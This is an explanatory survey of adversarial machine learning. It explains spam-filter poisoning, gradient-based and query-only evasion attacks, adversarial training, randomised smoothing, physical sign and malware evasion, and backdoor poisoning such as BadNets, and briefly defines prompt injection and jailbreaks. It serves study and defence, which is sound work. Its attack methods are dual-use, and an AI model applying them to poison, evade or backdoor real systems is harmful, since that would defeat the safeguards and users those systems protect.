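# Attacks on machine learning systems: the known threats, how practitioners perceive them, and why defence lags

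## How a machine learning system is built and where it can be attacked

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning systems and of defences against them. A machine learning system learns its behaviour from examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. A spam filter built this way uses a record of which words appeared in past spam and in past legitimate mail, rather than a list of forbidden phrases. Learning from examples gives attackers routes that ordinary programs do not have. Attackers who can influence the examples can influence the system's behaviour, and those who can only send inputs can still search for ones that the system gets wrong.

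Much of the current vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They separate predictive systems, which assign a label or a number to an input, from generative ones, such as the large language models behind chatbots. They put the research literature at more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024. Most of the basic ideas are much older than chatbots and are easiest to see in a spam filter.

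### A spam filter, from first data to retraining

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, studies SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time. In the paper's setting, an organisation runs one filter for all its staff and retrains it periodically, say every week, on the mail they have all received.

Outsiders are involved from data collection onwards, because the data are incoming mail and anyone who knows an address at the organisation can add a message. Each message then needs a label, either spam or "ham", the trade's word for legitimate mail. Where users supply the labels, attackers can too. Bursztein (2018), who then led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that advanced spammer groups regularly reported large amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam". He counted at least four large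 attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

SpamBayes learns by counting the messages that contain each word. It divides the share of spam messages containing the word, *s*, by the sum of that share and the share of ham messages containing it, *h*, to get a raw score of *s* / (*s* + *h*). If "invoice" appears in 1% of the spam and 9% of the ham, its score is 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.1, which counts towards ham. A correction pulls the scores of rare words towards a preset value, so that one or two occurrences do not determine the score. An attacker can change the learned scores without breaking into the system, because every training message that contains "invoice" and is labelled as spam raises the word's score.

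In deployment, the filter combines the scores of the most significant words in a new message into one number between 0 and 1. By default, a message scoring up to 0.15 is ham, one scoring above 0.9 is spam, and anything between is "unsure". At this stage, an outsider writes the input that the filter judges. Bursztein describes a spammer who noticed that Gmail displayed only the last copy of a repeated attachment, and put an invisible copy full of reputable domain names before it. A spammer with a mailbox on the same service can also send test messages, see how the filter classifies them and work out how it decides, so Bursztein advises operators to give as little feedback as possible and to delay it.

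Retraining adds mail received during deployment to the training set, so an attacker who missed the first round gets another chance every week. Nelson and colleagues use the term "contamination assumption" for the premise that attackers can get messages into the training data. It holds under most ways of running a filter. If the organisation retrains on all its mail, the attack messages are included. If staff label a training set by hand, the messages are included and correctly labelled as spam. If the organisation retrains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker may still be able to get messages in by writing ones that the current filter misjudges.

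In experiments by Nelson and colleagues, the attacker could write the bodies of messages but not the headers, and every attack message was labelled "spam". With a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 attack messages were still enough to make the spam filter useless. Nelson and colleagues point out that the 1% figure understates the size of the attack, because the messages contained whole dictionaries. When attack messages made up 2% of the messages, they contained six to seven times as many words as the original mail.

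A deployed model also has other software around it. Gmail, in Bursztein's account, combined a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep learning classifier and further components, so a spammer had to get past all of them at once. Combining components can also create weaknesses. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, had full access to deployed systems with millions of users and found that the vulnerabilities often came from how program logic combined the outputs of several models. Making each model more accurate does not fix such errors.

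### Notation

The filter is one case of a general scheme. Write *X* for the training inputs and *Y* for their labels, so that one example (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) is a message together with "spam" or "ham". The parameters, *ω*, are the numbers that training sets: word scores in SpamBayes, connection weights in a neural network. The trained model turns a new input *x* into a prediction *f*(*x*). (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, write *F*(*ω*, *x*), which keeps the dependence on the parameters in view.) A loss function ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) measures how wrong a prediction is. It is zero when the prediction equals the label, and a common choice is the squared error, (*f*(*x*) − *y*)². Training then looks for the parameters with the smallest total loss over the training set:

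*ω*\* = argmin over *ω* of Σᵢ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

SpamBayes gets its word scores by counting and skips this search, while neural networks carry it out in many small steps.

Minimising loss on old data is sensible only if new data will resemble the old. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) call this condition stationarity, meaning that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training set. An attacker has good reason to violate it. Different attacks target different parts of the formula. Poisoning, which is tampering with training data or labels, changes the terms (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) inside the sum. Evasion changes *x* after training has fixed *ω*. An attacker seeking confidential information uses the outputs *f*(*x*) to infer *ω* or *X*.

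### Threat models

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it. A threat model is a description of what that attacker wants, knows and can change.

Attackers' goals fall into three categories taken from general computer security. An attack on availability makes the system useless to its legitimate users, for example by causing a spam filter to send so much real email to the spam folder that staff switch it off. An attack on integrity changes particular outputs but leaves the system generally working. An attack on confidentiality extracts the model or facts about its training data, which the owner meant to keep private. Vassilev and colleagues classify such attacks under "privacy".

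An attack can count as an availability attack under one definition and an integrity attack under another. Nelson and colleagues describe a contractor who sends a company spam containing the names of rival firms and their products, so that the retrained filter discards the rivals' bids. They class this as an availability attack because legitimate mail is lost. Under the definition that Grosse and colleagues use, an integrity attack preserves overall performance but spoils specific outputs, so the contractor's attack fits better under integrity. Stating clearly which outputs the attacker means to change matters more than choosing the label.

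Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and usually everything else about it, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between and may, for instance, know the model's architecture but not its parameters. White-box assumptions are strong, but Vassilev and colleagues defend them as a way to test a system against the worst case. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, which studies a widely used type of classifier, assumes the attacker has the exact training data. It calls this "generally, an unrealistic assumption" and adds that a real attacker could use a surrogate set drawn from the same distribution. Barreno and colleagues assume the attacker knows the learning algorithm, as is standard practice in security.

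Vassilev and colleagues distinguish six attacker capabilities: control over part of the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the model's source code, the inputs at deployment, and query access. The malicious contractor needs very little of this. He wants certain bids to disappear, can guess many of the words in them, and can send email. Grosse and colleagues would also consider money, since an attack makes sense only if its benefit exceeds its cost.

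The main attacks sort by stage and goal as follows.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Stage | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Tampers with training data or labels so that the trained model behaves badly | Training | Availability, or integrity when aimed at chosen inputs |
| Backdoor | Plants behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger | Training, then deployment | Integrity |
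| Evasion | Changes an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output | Deployment | Integrity |
| Model extraction | Copies a model's parameters or behaviour by querying it | Deployment | Confidentiality of the model |
| Membership inference | Works out from outputs whether a given record was in the training data | Deployment | Confidentiality of the data |
| Prompt injection | Hides instructions in material that a language model reads and then follows | Deployment | Availability, integrity or confidentiality |

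Researchers disagree on some cells. Grosse and colleagues put poisoning under availability alone, while Vassilev and colleagues also recognise targeted poisoning, which spoils the output for a few chosen inputs. For generative systems, the NIST taxonomy adds another attacker goal, misuse, which means getting around a developer's restrictions on harmful requests. Users can do this by typing the prompt themselves, and the NIST report uses "prompt injection" for this direct case too.

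### What counts as an attack on a model

A fraudster who uses a language model to write convincing letters to pensioners is attacking the pensioners, with the model as his tool. If its developer trained the model to refuse such requests and he tricks it into complying, he has attacked the model as well. The distinction is harder to draw when both sides use a model, as in "Bayes vs. Bayes", an experiment that the programmer John Graham-Cumming presented in 2004 and that Barreno and colleagues summarise. The adversary trains a second spam filter on feedback from the filter under attack, then uses the second filter to find words that get spam past the first. This is an attack on a model because the adversary makes the original filter give wrong verdicts, while the second filter is only a tool. Attackers on machine learning routinely use models of their own. One common method, as Grosse and colleagues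 note, is to compute an attack on one model and transfer it to another that the attacker cannot access.

Attacks can be hard to tell from accidents. Researchers have used carefully designed stickers to cause errors in road sign recognition, but mud or a low sun might also make a car's camera system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The image and the output could be identical in both cases, because only the intent differs. Vassilev and colleagues leave unintended flaws out of their taxonomy, which is a reasonable way to define the field but doesn't help an engineer trying to identify an attack from a log. Evtimov and colleagues explain that a model's behaviour is statistical, so an odd result may come from an attack or from something new in the world. The same difficulty affects surveys, because some respondents report ordinary failures as attacks.

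Attacks differ from accidents over time, because an attacker may adapt after engineers retrain the model, while mud on a sign does not. An accident rate is also a poor measure of vulnerability to attack. A model that misreads one sign in 100,000 in normal driving could still misread every sign that an attacker has prepared, because the attacker chooses the inputs. The sign need not be real. Evtimov and colleagues cite an experiment that projected false stop signs, pedestrians and lane markers onto and around a road, and made an autonomous vehicle stop or leave its lane. The vision model arguably recognised exactly what was in front of it, but the vehicle still did what the attacker wanted, which is a reason to draw up the threat model for the whole system.

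The remaining distinction is between attacks on learned behaviour and ordinary break-ins. Barreno and colleagues use "attack" for acts against the learner and "intrusion" for acts against the computer. Vassilev and colleagues likewise leave attacks on the hosting platform to traditional cybersecurity. An intruder who breaks into a server and copies the file of parameters gets what a model extraction attacker wants, probably in a better copy, and Grosse and colleagues observe that direct access makes extraction by queries unnecessary. But the intruder has not exploited anything specific to machine learning, and could have stolen payroll records the same way.

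An intruder who breaks into a server and alters the training data has carried out two kinds of attack, intrusion and then poisoning. Fixing the server's vulnerability will not undo the poisoning, because the bad behaviour stays in *ω* until somebody retrains on clean data. It seems best to classify each step of such an incident separately. The distinction matters in practice because patches and passwords stop intruders, but they would not stop the attackers in the SpamBayes experiments, who only had to send mail.

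### Origins

According to Barreno and colleagues' summary, Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved in 1993 that a learner which must keep its error rate below *ε* can in general tolerate an adversary only if he controls less than *ε*/(1 + *ε*) of the training points. For a 5% error rate, that is about 4.8% of the data. Practical work came later and began with spam, and much of it dates from 2004. That year, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues objected in *Adversarial Classification* that essentially all data mining algorithms assume the data is independent of what the data miner does. Spammers and fraudsters in fact study a classifier and adapt to it, so its performance can fall quickly after deployment. The paper modelled this as a game in which each feature the adversary changes reduces his net gain. Graham-Cumming's two filters also date from 2004, as does a technical report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd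 at Dalhousie University, who added common English words to spam and found that the filter they trained on it lost precision. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) used that report to distinguish attacks that get spam delivered from attacks that make a filter treat innocent words as signs of spam.

In a 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues classified attacks by whether the attacker influences training or only probes the trained system, whether they target particular inputs or seek any error they can get, and whether they break integrity or availability. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a paper by Huang, Joseph and colleagues expanded from a 2010 talk, described an emerging field under that name. Its examples were still largely filters and intrusion detectors. The field moved to the centre of machine learning research after a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed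 that minor changes to the input of a neural network for vision could drastically change its output. Evtimov and colleagues trace the academic study of adversarial examples against neural networks to that paper.

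## Evasion attacks on trained models

The altered images that Szegedy and colleagues presented in 2013 are the best-known case of evasion. Training adjusts the parameters *ω* to make the loss small, while an evasion attack leaves them alone and adjusts the input *x* to make the loss large:

maximise ℓ(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over *δ*, subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *e*

Here *y* is the correct label and *δ* is the perturbation, a list of changes with one entry for each feature of the input. For an image, the features are the brightness values of its pixels. The bars around *δ* stand for its size, which may not exceed the limit *e*. If the model misclassifies *x* + *δ*, the altered input is an adversarial example. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, and minimises the loss for that answer instead.

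The limit is meant to keep the correct answer the same. Without one, the attacker could replace a photograph of a stop sign with a photograph of a speed limit sign, and a model that changed its answer would be right. Most research measures the size of a change in one of two ways. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single feature. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that if brightness runs from 0 to 1, a Euclidean limit of 1 lets the attacker change one pixel by all 255 steps of an ordinary digital image, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

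The limit on how much an attacker may change an image can also be too large for a robustness test to be meaningful. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniformly grey, which would fool any classifier. They raise this as an objection to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.7.

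### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with a linear model. Such a model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and chooses a class by the sign of the total. To lower the score as far as a maximum-norm limit *e* allows, the attacker lowers every feature that has a positive weight by *e* and raises every feature that has a negative weight by *e*. All the changes then push the same way, and the score falls by

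*e* × Σᵢ |*wᵢ*|

Suppose a model has 1,000 features, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and an input scores +2. If features run from 0 to 1 and *e* is 0.05, a twentieth of that range, shifting every feature by *e* against the sign of its weight lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 5, to −3. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, converts a score *s* into a probability as 1/(1 + exp(−*s*)), so the probability of the correct class drops from 0.88 to 0.05. With ten features, the same attack would lower the score by only 0.05.

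Random noise of the same size does far less damage, because its effects mostly cancel. If a coin toss decided the direction of each of the 1,000 changes, the score would typically move by about 0.16 (0.05 × 0.1 × √1,000). A model that handles grainy photographs well can therefore still fail against an attacker.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested an evasion attack on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they shifted every pixel by a quarter of its range in the direction that most increased the model's error, the error rate rose to 99%. People can still read the digits after this change because nearly every pixel in the dataset, MNIST, is either ink or blank.

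It is less clear that the same account covers deep neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it does, because engineers build networks from nearly linear components to make them easier to train. In many networks, the space of possible inputs divides into regions within which the output is a linear function of the input. The linear account assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption. In its experiments, the two images lay in different regions, and the adversarial direction crossed more region boundaries than a random direction did.

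This result is stronger evidence against the explanation than against the attack. Adding up many small effects gives the exact worst case for a linear model but only an approximation for a deep network. The approximation gets worse farther from the starting image, so an attacker has reason to take several short steps instead of one long one.

### Attacks that need the parameters

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input lists how fast the loss rises as each feature rises. A white-box attacker can compute it by backpropagation, the procedure that training itself uses. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, keeps only the signs of these numbers and moves every feature by the full limit:

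*x*′ = *x* + *e* · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*))

This is the worst possible change within the limit for logistic regression, but only a guess for a deep network, based on the slope at one point. The guess takes little compute and is often good enough. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.25, one type of neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. Photographs need much smaller changes. In the paper's example, a change of 0.007 per pixel, equal to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, changed how GoogLeNet, a leading image model of the time, classified the image.

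Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. The attacker starts from a random point within the limit, computes the gradient there and takes a short step in the direction of its signs. If any feature has moved further than *e* from its original value, he sets it back to the limit. He then repeats the process with a fresh gradient, which lets the attack follow a loss that curves, as a single FGSM step cannot. A network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks classified 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

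### Attacks that need only answers

An attacker without the target's parameters can compute gradients on his own model to make adversarial examples that may also fool the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this using only the target's output labels, without access to its training data. Their attacker starts with a small set of inputs, such as ten images of each digit, and has the target label them. He trains a substitute model on these labels. He then makes a new image from each one in the set by shifting it in the direction that changes the substitute's output fastest, and has the target label the new images. The set doubles with each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. Random noise images did not work as queries, because the substitute learned nothing useful from them.

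The attacker then runs a gradient attack on the substitute and sends the resulting adversarial examples to the target. A model hosted by MetaMind, an online deep learning service, misclassified 84.24% of them. Models that the researchers had trained through Amazon's and Google's services misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports the same rates for Amazon and Google with only 800 queries, using a sampling method that stops the set from doubling. It also reports that adversarial examples transfer between different kinds of model, such as support vector machines and decision trees. Papernot and colleagues found that the gradients of the substitute and target were correlated, which helps explain why the attack works.

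Attacks transfer less well to a model that its developers have hardened. When Mądry and colleagues ran seven-step PGD on an independently trained copy of their hardened network, the original classified 64.2% of the resulting examples correctly, compared with 50.0% when the attack used its own gradients. Examples computed on a copy with ordinary training lowered the original's accuracy only from 87.3% to 86.0%.

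Other attackers use no substitute model and rely only on queries to the target. If the target returns a score for each class, the attacker can see whether a change brought him closer to an error. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple method that uses these scores. In the maximum-norm version, the attacker first adds vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with a random pattern of +*e* and −*e* across the colour channels, where *e* is the largest change allowed to any colour value. He then picks a square at a random position, shifts the colours inside it by the full *e* and queries the target. He keeps the square if it reduces the correct class's lead over the next-highest class, and otherwise discards it. The squares get smaller according to a fixed schedule, designed for a budget of 10,000 queries. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs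 in 1,000 classes, the attack needed on average between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries than the best previous method of its kind.

On some benchmarks the Square Attack beat white-box attacks, although it uses far less information. Some defences make a model's gradients useless for finding adversarial examples without removing those examples. This hinders attacks that follow gradients but doesn't affect the Square Attack, which tries squares at random.

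The most restricted attacker sees only the final label. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, argue that this is the usual situation with real products. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model labels differently from the original photograph, such as random noise, and moves towards the photograph while keeping the label wrong. In each round, the attacker first makes a random sideways move that leaves the distance to the photograph unchanged. If the label is still wrong, the attacker takes a small step towards the photograph and checks again. The attacker adjusts the length of the sideways moves until about half of them keep the wrong label, the proportion expected where the boundary between the two labels is nearly flat.

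Brendel and colleagues compared the size of the changes made by the Boundary Attack with those made by attacks that use gradients. On 250 ImageNet photographs and the ResNet-50 network, the Boundary Attack's median squared change per value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. The figure was 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for Carlini and Wagner's method, both strong gradient attacks. The Boundary Attack also worked on brand and celebrity recognition models from Clarifai, a commercial provider.

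Later work has focused on reducing the number of queries. Many label-only attacks compare directions of change by finding exactly how far the image must move in each before the label flips, which takes several queries per direction. *ADBA* (2024) avoids this by testing two directions at the same distance. If only one flips the label, that direction is better, and the attacker does not need to find the exact distance for either. In tests on six image models, this raised the success rate within a limited number of queries.

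Keeping the parameters secret and returning only labels therefore makes evasion harder but doesn't prevent it. Hiding the response altogether is a stronger obstacle, because every query attack described here needs a quick answer that the attacker can link to a particular input. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes "invisible" systems, such as a detector of network intrusions, whose ordinary users may never learn whether, when or why the system reacted.

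### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train the model on adversarial examples. When Goodfellow and colleagues added FGSM examples to an MNIST network's training data, its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or more, as one would expect, since random changes cancel out.

Mądry and colleagues turned the idea into a problem with two nested parts:

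minimise over *ω* the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ maximum over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *e* of ℓ(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the worst allowed change to each example, and in the outer part, the defender chooses parameters that keep the loss low even after that change. In practice, the defender runs PGD on each training batch, replaces the examples with the results and updates the parameters as usual. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions if the inner search finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

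Using PGD for the inner part matters because networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples with a large limit learned to recognise that narrow set of changes and had no resistance to PGD. On MNIST, at a limit of 0.3, a network trained with PGD classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the limit was 8 of the 255 brightness steps, and accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under attack. The second figure is the network's robust accuracy, the share of inputs classified correctly under the strongest tested attack within a stated limit.

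If the defender could solve the inner part exactly and the resulting loss were close to zero, no allowed change would fool the model on those examples. PGD only approximates the solution. To test the approximation, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better. The clustering is good evidence for this but not proof, and it doesn't cover attacks that work by other means. Cohen and colleagues note that, for any single prediction, one can usually say only that a specific attack failed to find an adversarial example.

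The protection is also narrow. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, cites several studies in which networks trained with PGD resisted mainly the types of attack used in training. For example, a model trained to resist tiny changes to every pixel may still be fooled by large changes to a few pixels.

Training against PGD also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on unmodified images with ordinary training, but about eight percentage points less when trained to resist attacks. Training takes longer because seven steps of PGD add seven gradient computations to every update, for roughly eight times the computation. The network must also be larger. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some assigned every image to the same class.

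### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee. The defender takes any classifier *f*, adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, and returns the class that *f* chooses most often. Write *σ* for the standard deviation of the noise, *p*₁ for the probability that *f* returns the most common class on noisy copies of *x*, and *p*₂ for the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every perturbation with a Euclidean norm below

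*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

The function Φ⁻¹ gives the value that a standard normal variable falls below with a given probability. That value is 1.28 for a probability of 0.9 and −1.28 for a probability of 0.1. With noise of 0.5 and class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the certified radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The proof considers the worst classifier consistent with the observed probabilities. Moving the input by *δ* moves all its noisy copies by *δ*. With two classes, the worst classifier for this move has a flat boundary at right angles to *δ*. The probability of the original class then falls from *p*₁ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − ‖*δ*‖/*σ*), where Φ gives the area under the bell curve up to a point. In the example, a perturbation of size 0.3 lowers the probability from 0.9 to no less than 0.75, so the majority answer stands. At size 0.64, the probability could reach 0.5, and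 the guarantee ends. No larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about *f*, because *f* might be this worst classifier.

The guarantee covers every attack within the radius, including attacks not yet invented and attacks by someone who knows all the parameters. But it only means that the answer will not change, so a wrong answer can also have a certificate. Cohen and colleagues therefore count an image towards certified accuracy only if the answer is correct and the radius is large enough. Their ImageNet results, with the best noise level for each radius, were as follows.

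| Certified radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Noise level *σ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

More noise gives a larger radius but lowers accuracy, because the noise also hides the content of the image. The radii are visually small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, and a perturbation of size 0.5 spread evenly over all of them changes each by about a third of one brightness step.

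Certification also takes computing time, because nobody can calculate *p*₁ and *p*₂ exactly for a neural network and the defender has to estimate them from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds on ImageNet and left a chance of at most 0.1% that a certificate was wrong. Prediction without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because no class was far enough ahead. An attacker can force frequent abstentions, without producing a wrong answer, by choosing a change that brings two classes close together.

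The certificate also applies only to the Euclidean norm. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions to regions of other shapes and negative results on the limits of smoothing.

### Objects, programs and visible changes

The definition at the start of this section fits digital images better than other targets. Research has also concentrated on images. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues collected from the top four security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 63% focused on computer vision.

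An attacker who alters a physical object cannot set pixel values directly, because distance, angle and light all affect what the camera records. Papernot and colleagues made an image of a stop sign that a network classified as a yield sign, but using it on a car would have meant altering the image inside the car's own software. A slight rotation or a change in lighting can be enough to undo such a perturbation. The attacker can compensate by looking for one change that works across many views:

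maximise over *δ* the average over *v* of ℓ(*f*(*v*(*x* + *δ*)), *y*)

where *v* is a random change of viewpoint or lighting. Physical attacks that survive a change of view do exist. Researchers 3D-printed a toy turtle with a surface pattern that made Google's image classifier label it a rifle from whatever angle they showed it.

A physical attack does not have to involve optimisation. Researchers at the security company McAfee stuck a two-inch strip of black tape on a speed limit sign and tested it on a Tesla with an older camera system made by Mobileye. The car set its speed 50 mph over the limit. This single demonstration does not establish how often the attack would work on other signs, on other cars or in other weather, but it shows how little equipment an attacker may need. Nick Frosst, a researcher at Google Brain, has objected that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign could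 more easily remove the sign. That is a fair point about vandals, but a road authority can notice a missing sign more easily than a strip of tape.

The tape also exceeds the usual limits on the size of a change to the image. If it darkens 100 pixels of the camera image by 200 brightness steps each, the change has a Euclidean norm of about 7.8, counting a single colour channel, while the largest radius in the smoothing results above is 3.0. Its maximum norm is 200 steps, compared with the 8 that Mądry and colleagues allowed in training on CIFAR-10. Both defences could work as described and still offer no assurance against the tape.

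Changing a few bytes of a malicious program at random may stop it from running, while adding a megabyte of harmless padding leaves it working as before. Apruzzese and colleagues distinguish the feature space, meaning the numbers that the model receives, from the problem space of real files and web pages. A gradient attack can find features that may evade the detector, but the attacker still has to build a working program that has them. The GAMMA attack searches among working programs from the start. It copies content from harmless software into malicious Windows programs as padding or new sections, and uses a genetic algorithm to look for additions that evade the detector without making the file much larger. The resulting files also got past some commercial antivirus products. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, has said that the optimisation is cheap for criminals,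 but that building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious common mark is expensive.

In many settings, the people who see an altered input have not seen the original. The recipient of a spam message does not know which words the spammer added, and a passer-by may take tape on a sign for wear or graffiti. The change only has to look unremarkable, or go unseen by anyone who would act on it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. It is also a form of evasion that can be visible, because the user who writes the prompt has nobody to hide it from.

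Mądry and colleagues' formulation can cover such cases because it defines the attacker's options as a set *S* of allowed changes. A small ball around the input is only one example of *S*. For malware, *S* would contain every edit that leaves the program working, and for a road sign, every mark that drivers would ignore. The maximisation has the same form for any *S*, but a defender must be able to search *S* to train against it, and nobody has a formula for which marks drivers will ignore.

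## Data poisoning and backdoors

An attacker who can tamper with the training data can change what the model learns, whereas an evasion attacker has to take the trained model as it is. The simplest example is an average. Suppose 99 people report a value of 10 and an attacker reports 1,000. The mean is then 19.9, nearly double what every honest person reported, while the median, the middle value in order of size, is still 10. The attacker can move the mean to any value he likes by changing his number, but to control the median in the same way he would have to supply about half of all the values.

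Poisoning attacks differ in what the attacker wants to change. Indiscriminate poisoning makes the model less accurate overall, as the dictionary messages did to SpamBayes. Targeted poisoning changes the output for a few ordinary inputs, such as bids from a contractor's rivals. A backdoor makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a trigger, without changing its other behaviour. Staff soon notice a useless spam filter, and they may discover a missing bid when the bidder calls. A backdoored model passes ordinary tests, so staff may notice nothing until someone uses the trigger.

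### Training inside the attacker's search

The mean is the number with the smallest total squared distance to the data. Computing it is therefore a small case of training, and the attacker picks his value knowing how the training will respond. Write *C* for the clean examples, *P* for the attacker's examples and *A*(*ω*) for what the attacker gains from a model with parameters *ω*. His problem is then:

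maximise *A*(*ω*\*) over *P*, where *ω*\* = argmin over *ω* of Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*), summed over all (*x*, *y*) in *C* ∪ *P*

Poisoning is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation contains another. The attacker moves first, so the attacker's problem contains the defender's training. Adversarial training is also bilevel, but there the defender's problem contains the attacker's search.

The attacker's aim determines *A*. For indiscriminate poisoning, *A* is the model's total loss on clean test inputs. For targeted poisoning, it is high when the model gives the wrong answer the attacker wants on chosen inputs. For a backdoor, it rises when the model gives the attacker's answer on inputs with the trigger and falls when the model's answers on other inputs change.

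Solving the problem exactly would require training a new model for every candidate *P*, which is infeasible for a large language model. Attackers can instead follow gradients through a small surrogate model. They can also skip the optimisation and write examples that plainly show the association they want the model to learn. Most of the language model experiments described below use this second approach.

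In label flipping, the attacker changes only the labels of training examples, as spammers tried to do when they reported their own mail to Gmail as "not spam". A reviewer who compares each example with its label can catch this. Clean-label poisoning evades such a review because every label is correct. For example, the attacker might slightly alter the pixels of a dog photograph so that a network represents it internally much like a particular fish photograph. A reviewer would still see a dog and label it "dog", but training on it makes the network more likely to classify the fish photograph as a dog. The SpamBayes attack also needed no false labels, since every dictionary message really was spam.

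### A limit from learning theory

Kearns and Li showed in 1993 that no learner can guarantee an error rate below *e* once the malicious share of its training data reaches *e*/(1 + *e*). For an error rate of 10%, that share is about 9.1%.

Suppose a spam filter trains on 1,000 honest messages, 100 of which come from one sender whose mail is all legitimate. An attacker adds 100 messages from the same sender, labelled "spam". The filter now has 100 examples of each label for that sender and no other evidence to decide between them. It would have the same data if the sender were a spammer and the attacker had added 100 messages labelled "legitimate". Whichever label the filter chooses, it will be wrong in one of these two cases and misclassify 10% of honest messages. The attacker supplied 100 of the 1,100 training messages, or 9.1%. In general, to force an error rate of *e* on honest messages,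 the attacker must add as many messages as there are honest ones in dispute. If *b* is the attacker's share of the training data, then *b* = (1 − *b*)*e*, which gives *b* = *e*/(1 + *e*).

Attacks can succeed when far less than 9.1% of the training data is poisoned. The theorem identifies a point at which every learner fails, but a particular learner may fail much earlier, as the mean does with one bad value in 100. The theorem also concerns average error on ordinary inputs, which a backdoor barely raises because those inputs hardly ever contain the trigger. One backdoor described below succeeded when poison made up 0.00016% of the training data, a share more than 50,000 times smaller than 9.1%.

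### Backdoors

The standard early demonstration is *BadNets* (2017), by Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg. It considers a customer who pays someone else to train a network. A dishonest trainer copies some training images, adds a small mark to each copy and gives the copies a label of the trainer's choice. In the road sign experiment, the mark was a sticker, and stop signs with the sticker were labelled as speed limit signs. The resulting network classified unmarked signs about as well as an honestly trained one, but it misclassified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs.

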